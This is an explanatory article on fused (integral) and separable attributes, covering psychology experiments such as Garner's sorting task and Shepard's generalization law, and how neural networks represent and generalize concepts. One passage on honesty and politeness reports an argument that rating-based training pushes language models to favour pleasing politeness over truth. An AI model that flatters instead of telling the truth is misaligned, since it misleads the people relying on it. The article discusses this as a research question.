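# Fused and separate attributes in people and AI models, and how learned concepts generalize

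## What does it mean to fuse or separate two attributes?

An attribute is a property on which things can vary, such as size, hue, loudness, politeness or moral goodness. People can judge some attributes one at a time. Most adults, for example, can sort buttons by size and ignore their colours. But the brightness of a red patch (how light or dark it is) and its saturation (how vivid or greyish it is) are hard to judge separately, and a change in one tends to slow or mislead a person judging the other. Psychologists call two attributes separable if a person can judge one while ignoring the other, and integral if a person cannot. Both words describe behaviour, which psychologists measure with sorting and reaction-time tasks that go back to Wendell Garner's experiments. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* (Blunden, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes integral attributes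 as psychologically "fused". The word can also be applied to AI models. Attributes are fused in a person or a model when that person or model does not handle them independently.

Whether an attribute is fused or separate depends on which other attribute it is paired with. As Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021) point out in *REFRESH*, hue is separable from size but integral with saturation. Separability is also a matter of degree, and even size and colour are not perfectly separable. In *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps*, Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2026) recruited 200 people to read maps on which each state carried a symbol that varied in both size and colour. Participants clicked the correct state on about 88% of trials when they had to go by colour, and on about 80% when they had to go by size. Part of that gap may exist only because the sizes were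 harder to tell apart, since the experiment had no condition in which size varied alone. Separability also depends on experience, and Sanborn and colleagues cite evidence that colour experts separate the attributes of colour better than other people do.

### Concepts as regions

The difference between fused and separate attributes matters for concepts because a concept has to apply to things that differ from the examples it was learned from. A child who has learned the word "dog" from four dogs has to decide whether it applies to a fifth. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) describes this decision geometrically. Each attribute is an axis, or dimension, each object is a point, and the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the objects are. A concept is a region of this space, and generalizing means deciding which new points fall inside it.

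Gärdenfors also offers a simple rule for drawing the region from a few examples. The learner averages the known examples of each concept to get a typical case, or prototype, then assigns every new point to the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, this rule always produces convex regions, meaning that if two points belong to a region, every point between them belongs too. Gärdenfors holds that natural properties have this shape, and so predicts that no language has a single colour word meaning "green or orange".

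The rule depends on a measure of distance, which in turn depends on which attributes are fused. Gärdenfors groups attributes into domains, each of which is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. Hue, saturation and brightness make up the colour domain. A property such as "red" is a region in that one domain, while a concept such as "apple" combines regions from several (colour, shape, taste, size) and gives some domains more weight than others. Someone who learns "red" from cherries and ladybirds can therefore apply it to a barn, because size belongs to another domain. A learner who fused colour with size might hesitate to call the barn red, even after learning from the same examples.

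*Conceptual Spaces for Conceptual Engineering?* extends this geometry beyond perception to the concept of feminism. The axes for such a concept are much less obvious than those for colour, and the same is true of harm and moral goodness.

### Attributes inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. Developers train the network by running many examples through it while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The training distribution is the range of cases those examples come from, including how often each combination of attributes occurs. A case is off-distribution if it lies outside that range or combines attributes in a way that the training cases did not. If the training pictures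 show only red cubes and blue balls, a blue cube is off-distribution, even though the pictures include both blue things and cubes.

When a network processes an input, the units in each layer take on particular values. The list of these values is a vector, called the network's representation of the input at that layer. So a network, too, places each input at a point in a space, usually one with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through this space along which one attribute changes. A readout, or probe, is a simple classifier that reads an attribute from the representation. Most readouts are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

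The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode attributes as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many attributes for which researchers have found such directions in language models, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places, truthfulness and honesty. It also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Whether a readout works depends on choosing the right attribute. The survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts for "black stone or white stone" were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but readouts for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%, which showed that the network encoded the board using a different attribute from the one the researchers first had in mind.

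Concepts can also be treated as regions in a neural network. A linear readout with a cut-off divides the space with a flat boundary, so the region on each side is convex. Regions earlier in the network may not be convex, so Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured how convex they are. They took two inputs that a model put in the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their representations, and fed those points through the rest of the network to count how many were put in that class too. They found roughly convex regions in models of images, sound, text and human movement. The more convex a class was before the final stage of training, the better the model recognized it afterwards. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural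 Networks*, report a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behaviour in image models. These findings do not require a model's axes to match the ones people use.

### Correlated, entangled, or not singly usable

Three different facts about a pair of attributes are easy to confuse. The attributes may be correlated in a set of examples, so that things high on one are usually high on the other. A model may represent them along overlapping directions. Or a person or model may be unable to use either one on its own, which shows up in their behavior.

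A small calculation shows what overlap does. Suppose a network represents an object's size *s* and brightness *b* with just two numbers. Size has the direction (1, 0) and brightness the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the representation is their sum:

(*s* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*)

A readout along the size direction returns the first number, *s* + 0.6*b*, so the size reading rises when the object gets brighter, even if its size has not changed. Two attributes are entangled when changing one also shifts the reading of the other. If the two directions were at right angles, the 0.6 would be zero and brightness would not affect the size reading.

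Yet attributes that overlap can still be read separately. In the example, a readout that takes the first number and subtracts three quarters of the second returns exactly *s*. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found something similar when they tried to split an image model's representations into one part for content (the scene) and another for style (the artistic rendering). Sorting the individual units into two groups barely separated the two, because the same units served both. Rotating the space worked better, and a linear map that could use directions not at right angles worked best. With that map, pictures in the same style as a given picture were about 16 times as common among its nearest neighbours in the style part as among those in the content part. Pictures with the same content were about 5 times as common among its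 nearest neighbours in the content part as among those in the style part. Content and style can therefore be read separately, but Saha and colleagues did not test whether removing the content part would harm the model's recognition of objects and spare its judgement of texture.

Overlapping directions do not imply correlated attributes either. A space with a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more attributes than that, some directions must overlap, even if the attributes are unrelated. Researchers call this superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an extreme case, in which two attributes are stored in a single dimension. One attribute pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. If both are usually absent, and so rarely present together, a positive number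 almost always means the first attribute is present, and a negative number the second. A readout that can ignore negative values recovers each attribute almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

Attributes can be correlated without overlapping. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct twelve correlated attributes. When the networks had only a few dimensions, they represented correlated attributes with overlapping directions. As the number of dimensions approached twelve, they represented each attribute with a direction at right angles to the rest, even though the data were just as correlated. People can also use correlated attributes separately. Gärdenfors notes that colour and taste go together in fruit, but a shopper can see that a strawberry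 is red without knowing whether it is sweet.

People can also fuse attributes that are uncorrelated. Psychologists have created artificial attributes by morphing photographs of faces, so that one attribute runs from face A to face B and another from face C to face D. They pair every level of one with every level of the other, which keeps the two uncorrelated. Blunden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which variation along one morph interfered with judgements of the other. In their own experiments, with 16 participants, some people pooled the two morphs into one judgement and others processed them separately, side by side.

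Finally, a model can encode two attributes along perpendicular directions and still fail to use either one alone. Suppose a network stores the width and height of a rectangle this way, but its later layers multiply the two and pass on only the area. A probe could read width perfectly, but the network's output could never depend on width alone. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) makes the general point that a linear probe does not establish that a model uses an attribute in its task, and recommends intervening on the representation as a stronger test. Human colour vision offers a loose parallel. *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli* (Edmunds, Milton and Wills, 2025) notes that people find it easier to classify patches by saturation or by brightness than by an arbitrary mixture of the two. So saturation and brightness are real axes for people, even though people have trouble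 attending to just one of them.

### Honesty and politeness

The same distinctions apply to moral attributes. For example, an AI assistant may learn what a good reply is from examples or from people's ratings of its replies. Honesty and politeness are correlated in such data, because most highly rated replies have both and many of the poor ones have neither. But a reply can have one without the other. A curt message that an essay's argument is circular is honest but not polite, and insincere praise for a business plan that is bound to fail is polite but not honest.

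Several concepts of a good reply fit the usual examples equally well. One depends on honesty, another on politeness, and a third on a blend in which enough charm makes up for a falsehood. In the geometric picture, these are different regions that contain the same familiar points. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings has pushed language models towards politeness over truth, because it rewards cooperative conversation whether or not the claims have any grounding. This argument about incentives leaves open whether such a model lacks a separate representation of honesty or has one and gives it too little weight. Researchers have found directions for honesty in some language models, but these do not settle the question either, because measurements along them might still change with tone.

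People seem able to separate two attributes at least some of the time. Most can say that a tactless friend was both rude and right. It takes experiments to find out how much their irritation at how she said it affects their judgement of what she said.

If a model fuses attributes that people separate, the two may agree on every familiar case and differ on new ones. For example, if a model fuses truth with politeness, a test that contains only polite truths and rude falsehoods will not reveal the difference, however long it is. The same can happen when a model separates attributes that people fuse. Suppose a person and a model both learn a colour name from patches that are vivid and bright, and are then shown a patch that is just as vivid but nearly black. The person may judge by overall resemblance and decide that the name doesn't apply. A model that separates saturation from brightness may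 have learned a rule about saturation alone, and so apply the name. The central question is whether networks fuse and separate the same attributes as people do and, where they don't, what happens to their concepts off-distribution.

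## How do psychologists test whether people fuse two attributes?

Psychologists test whether people fuse two attributes by measuring speed and errors, because people's own reports are a poor guide. For example, people consistently feel the larger of two objects with the same mass as lighter, even when they know about the illusion. Yet most would say that they can judge the weight of a box without regard to its size. Burns (2014), in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, uses this example to show how intuition can mislead us about what we perceive independently.

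By the late 1960s, psychologists had three kinds of evidence that some pairs of attributes combine differently from others. Judgements of similarity fitted one distance formula for the size and tilt of a shape, and another for the brightness and saturation of a colour. With some pairs, people made fewer errors when a second attribute carried the same information as the one they were judging. Variation in an irrelevant attribute also slowed people down much more with some pairs than with others. According to Burns, Hyman and Well objected in 1967 that the similarity evidence was circular, because researchers classed a pair as fused when a certain formula fitted, then explained the fit by saying that the pair was fused. In 1970 Garner and Felfoldy combined the other two effects in one timed sorting task, so the distinction no longer rested on a single kind of measurement. Psychologists still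 use the task widely, and Algom and Fitousi (2016), in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit Garner with the field's shared definition of integral and separable attributes.

### Garner's sorting task

The task uses four stimuli that combine two levels of one attribute with two levels of another. Suppose they are colour patches, each light or dark and each vivid or greyish. The participant presses one key for light and another for dark, as fast as possible, in three kinds of block:

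- **Baseline.** Saturation stays fixed. The participant sees only vivid patches in one block and only greyish ones in another.
- **Correlated.** The two attributes change together. Every light patch is vivid and every dark patch is greyish, and another block reverses the pairing.
- **Filtering.** All four patches appear in random order, so saturation varies but has no bearing on the correct key.

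The participant then repeats the whole set while judging saturation and ignoring brightness. Two differences in average response time summarize the results:

Garner interference = time in filtering − time in baseline

Redundancy gain = time in baseline − time in correlated

People who can ignore saturation should take equally long in all three kinds of block, which is what happens with separable attributes. With integral attributes, people are fastest in the correlated block, where saturation varies with brightness and so helps them identify the answer. They are slowest in the filtering block, where saturation varies at random and distracts them.

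Garner and Felfoldy found the integral pattern for brightness and saturation in a single colour patch, whichever of the two people had to judge. When they instead used two colour chips side by side, one varying only in brightness and the other only in saturation, the differences between blocks disappeared, so the attributes were separable.

Many pairs fit neither pattern, and Garner later distinguished several others:

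| Pattern | Gain when correlated | Interference when random | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral | Yes | Yes | Brightness and saturation of one patch |
| Separable | No | No | Brightness and saturation on two chips |
| Configural | No | Yes | Directions of two parentheses |
| Asymmetric integral | Yes | One way only | Pitch and consonant of a syllable |
| Asymmetric configural | No | One way only | Size of a circle and tilt of its diameter |
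| Ideal | Yes | No | Gender and emotion of a face, in some pairings |

In the parentheses experiment, each of two parentheses could face left or right. People were fastest when they had to tell the closed pair, "()", from another arrangement. They seem to have attended to closure, an attribute the experimenters had not set out to vary. With syllables, people could ignore the consonant while judging the pitch, but they could not ignore the pitch while judging the consonant.

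Potts, Melara and Marks (1998), in *Circle size and diameter tilt*, studied another asymmetric pair, in which size interfered with judgments of tilt but not the reverse. In one experiment, 20 people saw circles 41 or 63 mm across, each with a diameter that leaned 11 degrees to one side or the other. They took 381 ms on average to judge the tilt when the size stayed fixed and 412 ms when it varied at random. They took 378 ms to judge the size when the tilt stayed fixed and 380 ms when it varied. In a later experiment, the researchers shortened the line to leave a 3 mm gap at each end, and the interference disappeared. They suggest that the points where the line meets the circle help to join the two attributes in perception.

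### How easy each attribute is to see

Potts and colleagues chose an angle of 11 degrees because it made the tilt about as easy to judge as the size. Without such matching, interference can reflect how difficult the judgement is, which makes it poor evidence of whether people fuse the two attributes. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested this with faces in *Discriminability effect on Garner interference*. Several earlier studies had found that a face's identity interferes with judgements of its expression, but that expression rarely interferes with judgements of identity. Some researchers had concluded that people perceive identity independently of expression.

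Wang and colleagues ran four experiments, each with eight photographs of two men looking angry or happy. They varied how hard identity was to judge mainly through the men's face shapes, and how hard expression was to judge by showing happiness with an open or closed mouth. In each experiment, 12 students judged identity and 12 others judged expression. The table gives their average times in milliseconds, with statistically reliable slowdowns in bold.

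| Identity | Expression | Judging identity: baseline → filtering | Judging expression: baseline → filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 473 → 479 | **512 → 558** |
| Hard | Easy | 517 → 538 (reliable) | 453 → 462 |
| Hard | Hard | **579 → 620** | **529 → 545** |
| Easy | Easy | 495 → 502 | 498 → 499 |

The slowdown of 21 ms for hard identities paired with easy expressions was also reliable, so filtering slowed people whenever the judgement was hard and never when it was easy. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who struggle to read one attribute of a face use the rest of the face to help, and that interference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people process identity and expression together. Their difficulty labels are open to question, though, because the "easy" expressions in the last experiment took 498 ms at baseline, only 14 ms less than the "hard" ones in the first.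 The gap was 71 ms in the separate groups of students they used to check difficulty, but each of these averages comes from just 12 people.

The same problem arises with numerals, which vary in numerical value and in printed size. Algom, Dekel and Pansky (1996) found that random variation in one did not disturb judgements of the other when both were about equally easy to judge. When one was easier, the interference was asymmetric. But a difference in difficulty does not explain every asymmetry. When Potts and colleagues made tilt easier to judge than size, the asymmetry weakened but did not reverse.

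Another weakness of many face experiments is that they repeat a handful of photographs, as Yankouskaya, Humphreys and Rotshtein (2014) point out in *The processing of facial identity and expression is interactive*. Participants can then learn to sort the photographs by lighting or grain, and may show no interference even if they cannot separate identity from expression.

### Angry men and happy women

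People tend to associate anger with men's faces and happiness with women's. Fitousi (2021), in *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*, asked whether people can still judge a face's emotion while ignoring its gender. He gave 28 students Garner's task with 40 photographs of angry and happy men and women. Each student completed 720 trials, judging emotion in half of them and gender in the other half.

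The attributes were separable by Garner's main measure, since neither judgement was reliably slower or less accurate in the filtering block than at baseline. But students were faster in the correlated block where all the men were angry and all the women happy, and did not benefit from the opposite pairing. Within the filtering block, they also recognized anger faster and with fewer errors on men's faces than on women's.

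These results are compatible because Garner interference is a difference between block averages. The two baseline blocks together contain the same four kinds of face as the filtering block, in the same proportions. If anger takes longer to recognize on a woman's face in both the baseline and filtering blocks, the delay raises both averages equally and cancels out in the subtraction. A stereotype can therefore bias individual judgements without producing any Garner interference. The same could happen with any two attributes that people expect to go together, such as honesty and politeness.

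Earlier studies of gender and emotion had conflicting results. Fitousi describes one that found no interference in either direction and another in which gender interfered with judgements of emotion but not the reverse.

### Tests that should agree

Garner argued that a concept based on a single experimental procedure is only another name for that procedure's result. He therefore wanted several different tests to agree before calling a pair of attributes integral, an approach known as converging operations.

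One test uses sets of three objects, or triads. Suppose card A is small and light grey. Card B is slightly larger and slightly darker, so it resembles A overall but matches it on neither attribute. Card C is the same size as A but much darker. Someone who sorts by overall similarity puts A with B, while someone who sorts by a shared attribute puts A with C. Burns reports that in experiments by Handel and Imai, people mostly sorted by overall similarity when the attributes were brightness and saturation, and by a shared attribute when they were size and lightness.

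Psychologists also ask people to divide four objects into two groups however they like. People tend to sort by whichever attribute differs more visibly if the attributes are integral, but often by a personal favourite if they are separable. When the objects were pairs of dots, about half the participants consistently sorted by the distance between the dots and the other half by the orientation of the pair, even though the experimenters had made the differences equally easy to see.

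In similarity scaling, people rate how different two objects look, and researchers work out whether differences on the two attributes add up or merge into one overall difference. *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions* (1988) applied Garner's converging tests to sounds and concluded that pitch and loudness are integral. Burns notes that in those results, interference grew when the experimenters replaced pitch and loudness with mixtures of the two, which should not happen if people hear only an undivided whole.

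Redundancy gains are weaker evidence than the other tests, because separable attributes can produce them too. In one experiment, people had to press a button if they saw anything green, or an X of any colour. They responded faster to a green X than to a target with only one of these features, although colour and shape are usually separable. Two independent processes can produce such a gain if people respond as soon as either one finishes. Suppose detecting green takes either 300 or 400 ms, with equal chances, and detecting an X does too. Each averages 350 ms alone, but the faster of the two averages 325 ms.

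There is a limit to what racing can achieve. If *T* is the response time, then for every time *t*:

P(*T* ≤ *t* with both features) ≤ P(*T* ≤ *t* with colour only) + P(*T* ≤ *t* with shape only)

If people give more fast responses than this allows, the two attributes are probably feeding into a shared decision. Yankouskaya and colleagues used such tests in experiments where people watched for a particular person or expression. People responded faster to a face with both targets than they would have if they processed identity and expression independently, which supports the view that the two interact.

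### Perception or decision?

A person might fuse two attributes in perception, so that a woman's angry face looks less angry to them than a man's. Or the two faces might look equally angry, but the person might require stronger evidence before calling a woman angry. General recognition theory, which Ashby and Townsend introduced in 1986, defines each possibility mathematically.

The theory assumes that the same face looks slightly different each time a person sees it. Let *x* be how angry it looks on one occasion and *y* how masculine it looks. For a face with emotion *i* and gender *j*, these impressions follow a joint probability distribution fᵢⱼ(x, y). The distribution of perceived anger alone is gᵢⱼ(x) = ∫ fᵢⱼ(x, y) dy, and that of perceived masculinity alone is hᵢⱼ(y). The theory then distinguishes three properties:

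- **Perceptual separability.** The distribution of perceived anger, for a given emotion, is the same for men's and women's faces: gᵢ₁(x) = gᵢ₂(x) for each emotion *i*.
- **Perceptual independence.** Within a single kind of face, such as angry men, the two impressions vary independently: fᵢⱼ(x, y) = gᵢⱼ(x) hᵢⱼ(y).
- **Decisional separability.** The person answers "angry" whenever *x* is above a cut-off *c*, and *c* is the same whatever the value of *y*.

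Any of these can fail while the others hold. Garner and Morton had already warned in *Perceptual Independence* (1969) that psychologists used "independence" both for a lack of correlation and for equal performance.

An example shows why the filtering task cannot distinguish a perceptual failure from a decisional one. Suppose perceived anger has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 for angry men's faces. If a person's cut-off for men is 0, they call about 84% of these faces angry. If angry women's faces average 0.5 and the cut-off is the same, the person calls about 69% of them angry. But the figure is also 69% if angry women's faces average 1, like the men's, and the person uses a cut-off of 0.5 for women. Response times do not distinguish the two cases either, because researchers usually assume that people respond more slowly when an impression is close to the cut-off, and the distances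 from the cut-off are the same in both cases.

Another difficulty is that random variation in the irrelevant attribute might briefly draw attention to it and slow people down, even if both kinds of separability hold (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2017, *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory*). Soto and colleagues recommend a test that uses only the filtering block. If people can separate emotion from gender, the whole distribution of response times for correct "angry" answers should be the same for men's and women's faces.

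Either this test or Garner's can show an effect when the other does not. Potts and colleagues found interference of 31 ms from the size of a circle, but detected no difference in response times between large and small circles within the filtering block. Fitousi found no interference from the gender of a face, but did find a clear difference within the filtering block. Shifting attention could explain the result with circles, and a bias towards particular combinations could explain the result with faces.

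To separate perception from decision, researchers usually ask people to identify both attributes at once and study which combinations they confuse. Fitousi did this with 30 other students, who saw each face for 40 ms between two masking patterns and reported both its gender and its emotion. They were right on about 68% of trials. The model that best fitted their errors violated all three properties. For angry male faces, for instance, the estimated correlation between looking masculine and looking angry was 0.40. He found the same three violations in 24 students who saw surprised faces instead of happy ones.

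These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, because even the identification task cannot fully separate perception from decision when each attribute has only two levels. The model Fitousi used separates them by assuming that everyone perceives the faces in a similar way and that people differ in their cut-offs and attention. It does not estimate an average cut-off, so he could show that decisions about emotion varied with gender, but not that this variation produced the stereotyped errors.

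### Why does irrelevant variation slow people down?

The filtering block differs from the baseline in several ways. It has four stimuli instead of two, so people see each one less often. With only two stimuli, participants can also avoid judging the attribute by repeating their last response if nothing has changed and switching if something has. This shortcut doesn't work in the filtering block. Finally, an attribute that varies carries information, which might itself make the task harder.

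In *The nature of Garner interference*, Niv, Moran and Algom added a condition called Roving Baseline to separate the effect of variation from that of information. In two experiments, they found that variation caused the interference, as Garner had supposed, and found no evidence that information or the number of stimuli mattered.

Burns tested the role of variation by adding a third attribute. Participants judged colour patches that differed in hue, saturation and brightness, or faces that differed in weight, age and gender. They slowed down, as usual, when one irrelevant attribute varied, but varying a second did not slow them further and often made them faster. This does not contradict Niv and colleagues if one varying attribute is enough to cause all the interference, but that would not explain the speedup. Burns found that none of the existing models predicts the speedup.

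Fitousi (2023), in *Dimensional Interaction is Driven by Feature Integration*, proposes that interference comes from memory of the previous trial. When people see a light, vivid patch, they briefly store "light" and "vivid" together. If the next patch is light but greyish, the repeated feature brings back the old combination, which no longer fits, and the response slows. This mismatch cannot occur in the baseline block, where the irrelevant attribute never changes. Fitousi found that, for integral attributes, larger interference went with greater slowing when one feature repeated and the other changed. Separable attributes did not show this pattern. Both effects shrank when he left more time between trials. His account could explain how variation in the irrelevant attribute slows responses, so it is compatible with the findings of Niv and colleagues. It also implies that the size of the interference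 depends on the pace of the experiment.

### Two kinds of pair, or a continuum?

Recent studies of charts and maps have found that attributes interfere with each other to many different degrees. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, asked 105 people to estimate one attribute of a simple figure, such as its length, tilt or area, while another attribute either stayed fixed or varied. Varying the colour of a line barely affected estimates of its length. The largest effect was on estimates of tilt when area varied. The typical error, calculated from the study's logarithmic scores, rose from about 9% of the scale to about 27%, roughly what guessing would produce. Varying tilt raised the error in estimates of area only from about 19% to 22%.

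Some of these effects may come from the stimuli. The study drew area as a filled square, which looks the same after a quarter turn, whereas the tilt trials used for comparison showed a line. Varying lightness disrupted estimates of saturation, while varying saturation hardly affected estimates of lightness. This may be because every colour in the study's colour system turns black at one end of the lightness scale and white at the other, which makes saturation invisible at both ends. The experiment also had no time limit, so it measured accuracy, whereas Garner's task mainly measures speed.

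In the map experiment by Talkad Sukumar and colleagues, accuracy fell more gradually from one pairing to the next. People clicked the correct state on 88% of trials when the symbols varied in colour and shape, 86% for size and shape, 84% for size and colour, and 82% for size and orientation. Accuracy was reliably higher for colour and shape than for size and colour or size and orientation, but no other difference was reliable. Accuracy within a pairing could also depend heavily on which attribute people had to use. When symbols varied in size and shape, people were right 94% of the time when going by shape and 76% when going by size. As with size and colour, something other than interference may explain part of this gap.

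Lee and colleagues take their results as evidence for a continuum from mild to severe interference. Potts and colleagues had argued earlier that a continuum does little more than restate the measurements, since it places each pair of attributes according to the interference already observed. It also has no natural place for asymmetric or configural pairs, and a gap of 3 mm can change a pair's position.

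Experience can also change whether people fuse two attributes. It seems to help colour experts separate the attributes of colour, but familiarity with a face can have the opposite effect. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe experiments in which identity and expression interfered with each other only when participants knew the faces. A finding that people fuse two attributes therefore applies to the people and stimuli tested, and a comparison between people and a neural network needs to use the same stimuli for both.

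## How does fusing attributes change what people generalize?

Fusing two attributes changes how different two things seem overall, and therefore which new things people apply a concept to. Suppose someone eats a mushroom, falls ill, and later finds two unfamiliar mushrooms. One is the same colour as the mushroom they ate but much larger. The other is somewhat larger and somewhat darker. Which one seems more likely to be poisonous depends on how the person combines the differences in size and colour. Psychologists have found that people combine differences in one way for separable attributes and in another for integral ones.

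### Shepard's law

In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a general law for how far people and animals extend what they have learned. Earlier experimenters had plotted generalization against physical differences, such as the gap in frequency between two tones, and the curves varied with the stimulus and the species. Some curves rose again at larger differences, as with tones an octave apart. Shepard instead worked out the distance between stimuli from how people confuse them.

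In one kind of experiment he used, people learn a different name for each stimulus. If *p*(A→B) is how often they call stimulus A by B's name, then the generalization between the two is

*g* = √[ *p*(A→B) *p*(B→A) / ( *p*(A→A) *p*(B→B) ) ]

For example, if people name each of two colours correctly 80% of the time and call each by the other's name 10% of the time, *g* is 0.125. A scaling program then arranges all the stimuli as points in a space, so that the pairs people confuse most lie closest together. The program uses only the order of the confusions, so it does not dictate how steeply *g* falls with distance. In every data set Shepard examined, the fall was roughly exponential. With a suitable unit of distance *d*,

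*g*(*d*) = exp(−*d*)

Generalization is then about 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at a distance of 2 and 5% at a distance of 3.

### City-block and Euclidean distance

When stimuli differ on two attributes, applying the law requires a rule for combining the differences. City-block distance adds them up, like the walking distance between two corners on a square grid of streets. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the points. On a graph with size on the first axis and darkness on the second, the poisonous mushroom is at (0, 0), the much larger mushroom is at (2, 0), and the one that differs in both size and darkness is at (1.3, 1.3).

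| New mushroom | City-block distance | Generalization | Euclidean distance | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 14% | 2 | 14% |
| (1.3, 1.3) | 2.6 | 7% | 1.84 | 16% |

City-block distance makes the larger mushroom nearly twice as likely as the other to be poisonous. Euclidean distance makes it slightly less likely.

People's responses tend to fit city-block distance when the attributes are separable and Euclidean distance when they are integral. Someone who separates size from colour should therefore be warier of the larger mushroom. If the axes were instead the brightness and saturation of the cap, people should be warier of the mushroom at (1.3, 1.3). Soto, Quintana and colleagues (2015), in *Why are some dimensions integral?*, describe the shape formed by the points to which people generalize equally. For the size and tilt of a line, the shape is a diamond with its corners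 on the axes, so generalization reaches further along each axis than between them. For saturation and brightness, it is close to a circle. A circle stays the same when rotated, so a circular pattern doesn't show which axes the experimenter used.

Both distances belong to one family, with an exponent *r* that equals 1 for city-block distance and 2 for Euclidean:

*d* = ( |*x*|^*r* + |*y*|^*r* )^(1/*r*)

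Blunden and colleagues note that many pairs that psychologists class as integral fit an exponent between 1 and 2. The two mushrooms are equally far from the first when *r* is about 1.6, so for such a pair the prediction could favor either mushroom.

Some separable pairs need an exponent below 1. Sanborn and colleagues describe sets of three objects, A, B and C, in which C matches A on one attribute and B on the other, while A and B match on neither. People may judge C very similar to both A and B, yet judge A and B very different. If every mismatch is 1 and *r* is ½, the distance from A to B is (1 + 1)² = 4, but the distances from A to C and from C to B add up to only 1 + 1 = 2. This can't happen with a true distance, because a direct route is never longer than a detour. The evidence for such judgements is strongest for objects with several parts that change shape. It is mixed for squares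 that vary in size and brightness, and absent for squares that vary in hue and saturation.

Real objects vary on both fused and separate attributes at once. *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* finds that no single exponent in the distance formula describes these objects well. It works better to calculate a distance within each group of attributes and then add the distances. This fits Gärdenfors's idea that the attributes of colour form one domain and size belongs to another.

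The city-block rule also seems to break down when stimuli are hard to tell apart. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky published tests using semicircles that were easy to confuse, and Shepard (1986), in *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*, acknowledged that the results appeared to contradict both the exponential curve and city-block distance for separable attributes. Shepard later proposed that random error in perception or memory matters more when stimuli are very similar or the test comes after a delay. This error rounds off the peak of the curve and turns the city-block diamond into an ellipse. The contrast between the two distances is therefore most useful for predicting how people treat clearly different cases.

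### Why the two distances arise

Shepard derived both the exponential curve and the two distances from a learner's uncertainty about what kinds of thing there are. A learner who ate the mushroom knows that it belongs to some poisonous kind, and that this kind covers a range of sizes and colours, which Shepard called a consequential region. The learner knows that the region includes the first mushroom, but not where its boundaries are. The chance that a new mushroom is poisonous is the chance that a region that includes the first mushroom also includes the new one.

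For size alone, if the region is an interval of length *m* that covers the point 0, its lower end is equally likely to be anywhere between −*m* and 0. The interval also covers a new point *x* in a fraction (*m* − |*x*|)/*m* of those positions, provided *m* is greater than |*x*|.

The learner must also allow for not knowing *m*. Suppose that, before the first mushroom, the learner expected longer intervals to be exponentially rarer, in proportion to exp(−*km*). An interval twice as long is twice as likely to have covered the first mushroom, so each length now gets a weight proportional to *m* exp(−*km*). To make the weights add up to 1, the density has to be *k*²*m* exp(−*km*), which has an average length of 2/*k*. Averaging over all possible lengths gives

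*g*(*x*) = ∫ *k*²*m* exp(−*km*) · (*m* − |*x*|)/*m* d*m* = exp(−*k*|*x*|)

where the integral runs from |*x*| to infinity. This is Shepard's law, with *k* setting the unit of distance. Other assumptions about *m* change the curve surprisingly little. According to Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, any reasonable choice gives an approximately exponential curve.

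Now add darkness as a second axis, so that the region becomes a rectangle. If its extent in size is unrelated to its extent in darkness, the chances of covering the new point on each axis are independent and multiply:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*k*|*x*|) · exp(−*k*|*y*|) = exp(−*k*(|*x*| + |*y*|))

The differences add up in the exponent, which is city-block distance.

If instead the region has the same extent on both axes, it is a square. A square that reaches far in one direction is probably a large one, so it probably reaches far in the other direction too. Generalization to a point that differs on both attributes is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. At the point (1, 1), with *k* = 1,

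*g*(1, 1) = ∫ *m* exp(−*m*) · ((*m* − 1)/*m*)² d*m* ≈ 0.219

with the integral running from 1 to infinity. Independent extents would give exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. A generalization of 0.219 corresponds to a distance of 1.52, much closer to the Euclidean distance of 1.41 than to the city-block distance of 2. The squares also reverse the order of the two mushrooms. The chance of being poisonous is still 0.135 for the one at (2, 0), but for the one at (1.3, 1.3) it rises from 0.074 to 0.147.

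In 1991, Shepard offered a possible reason why people fuse some attributes. He argued that two attributes become integral, or fused, if the kinds of things that matter to people have tended to vary widely on both or narrowly on both. They become separable if a kind's spread on one attribute does little to predict its spread on the other. The spreads can be correlated even if the values are not, so bright things need not usually be vivid.

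### Squares or tilted rectangles?

Like squares, rectangles whose side lengths are unrelated produce nearly circular patterns if they can lie at any angle. On Shepard's account, people believe that a kind extends about equally far on both integral attributes, whereas on the other account, which Soto and colleagues call the direction hypothesis, they believe that a kind can be long and thin in any direction, including a diagonal one.

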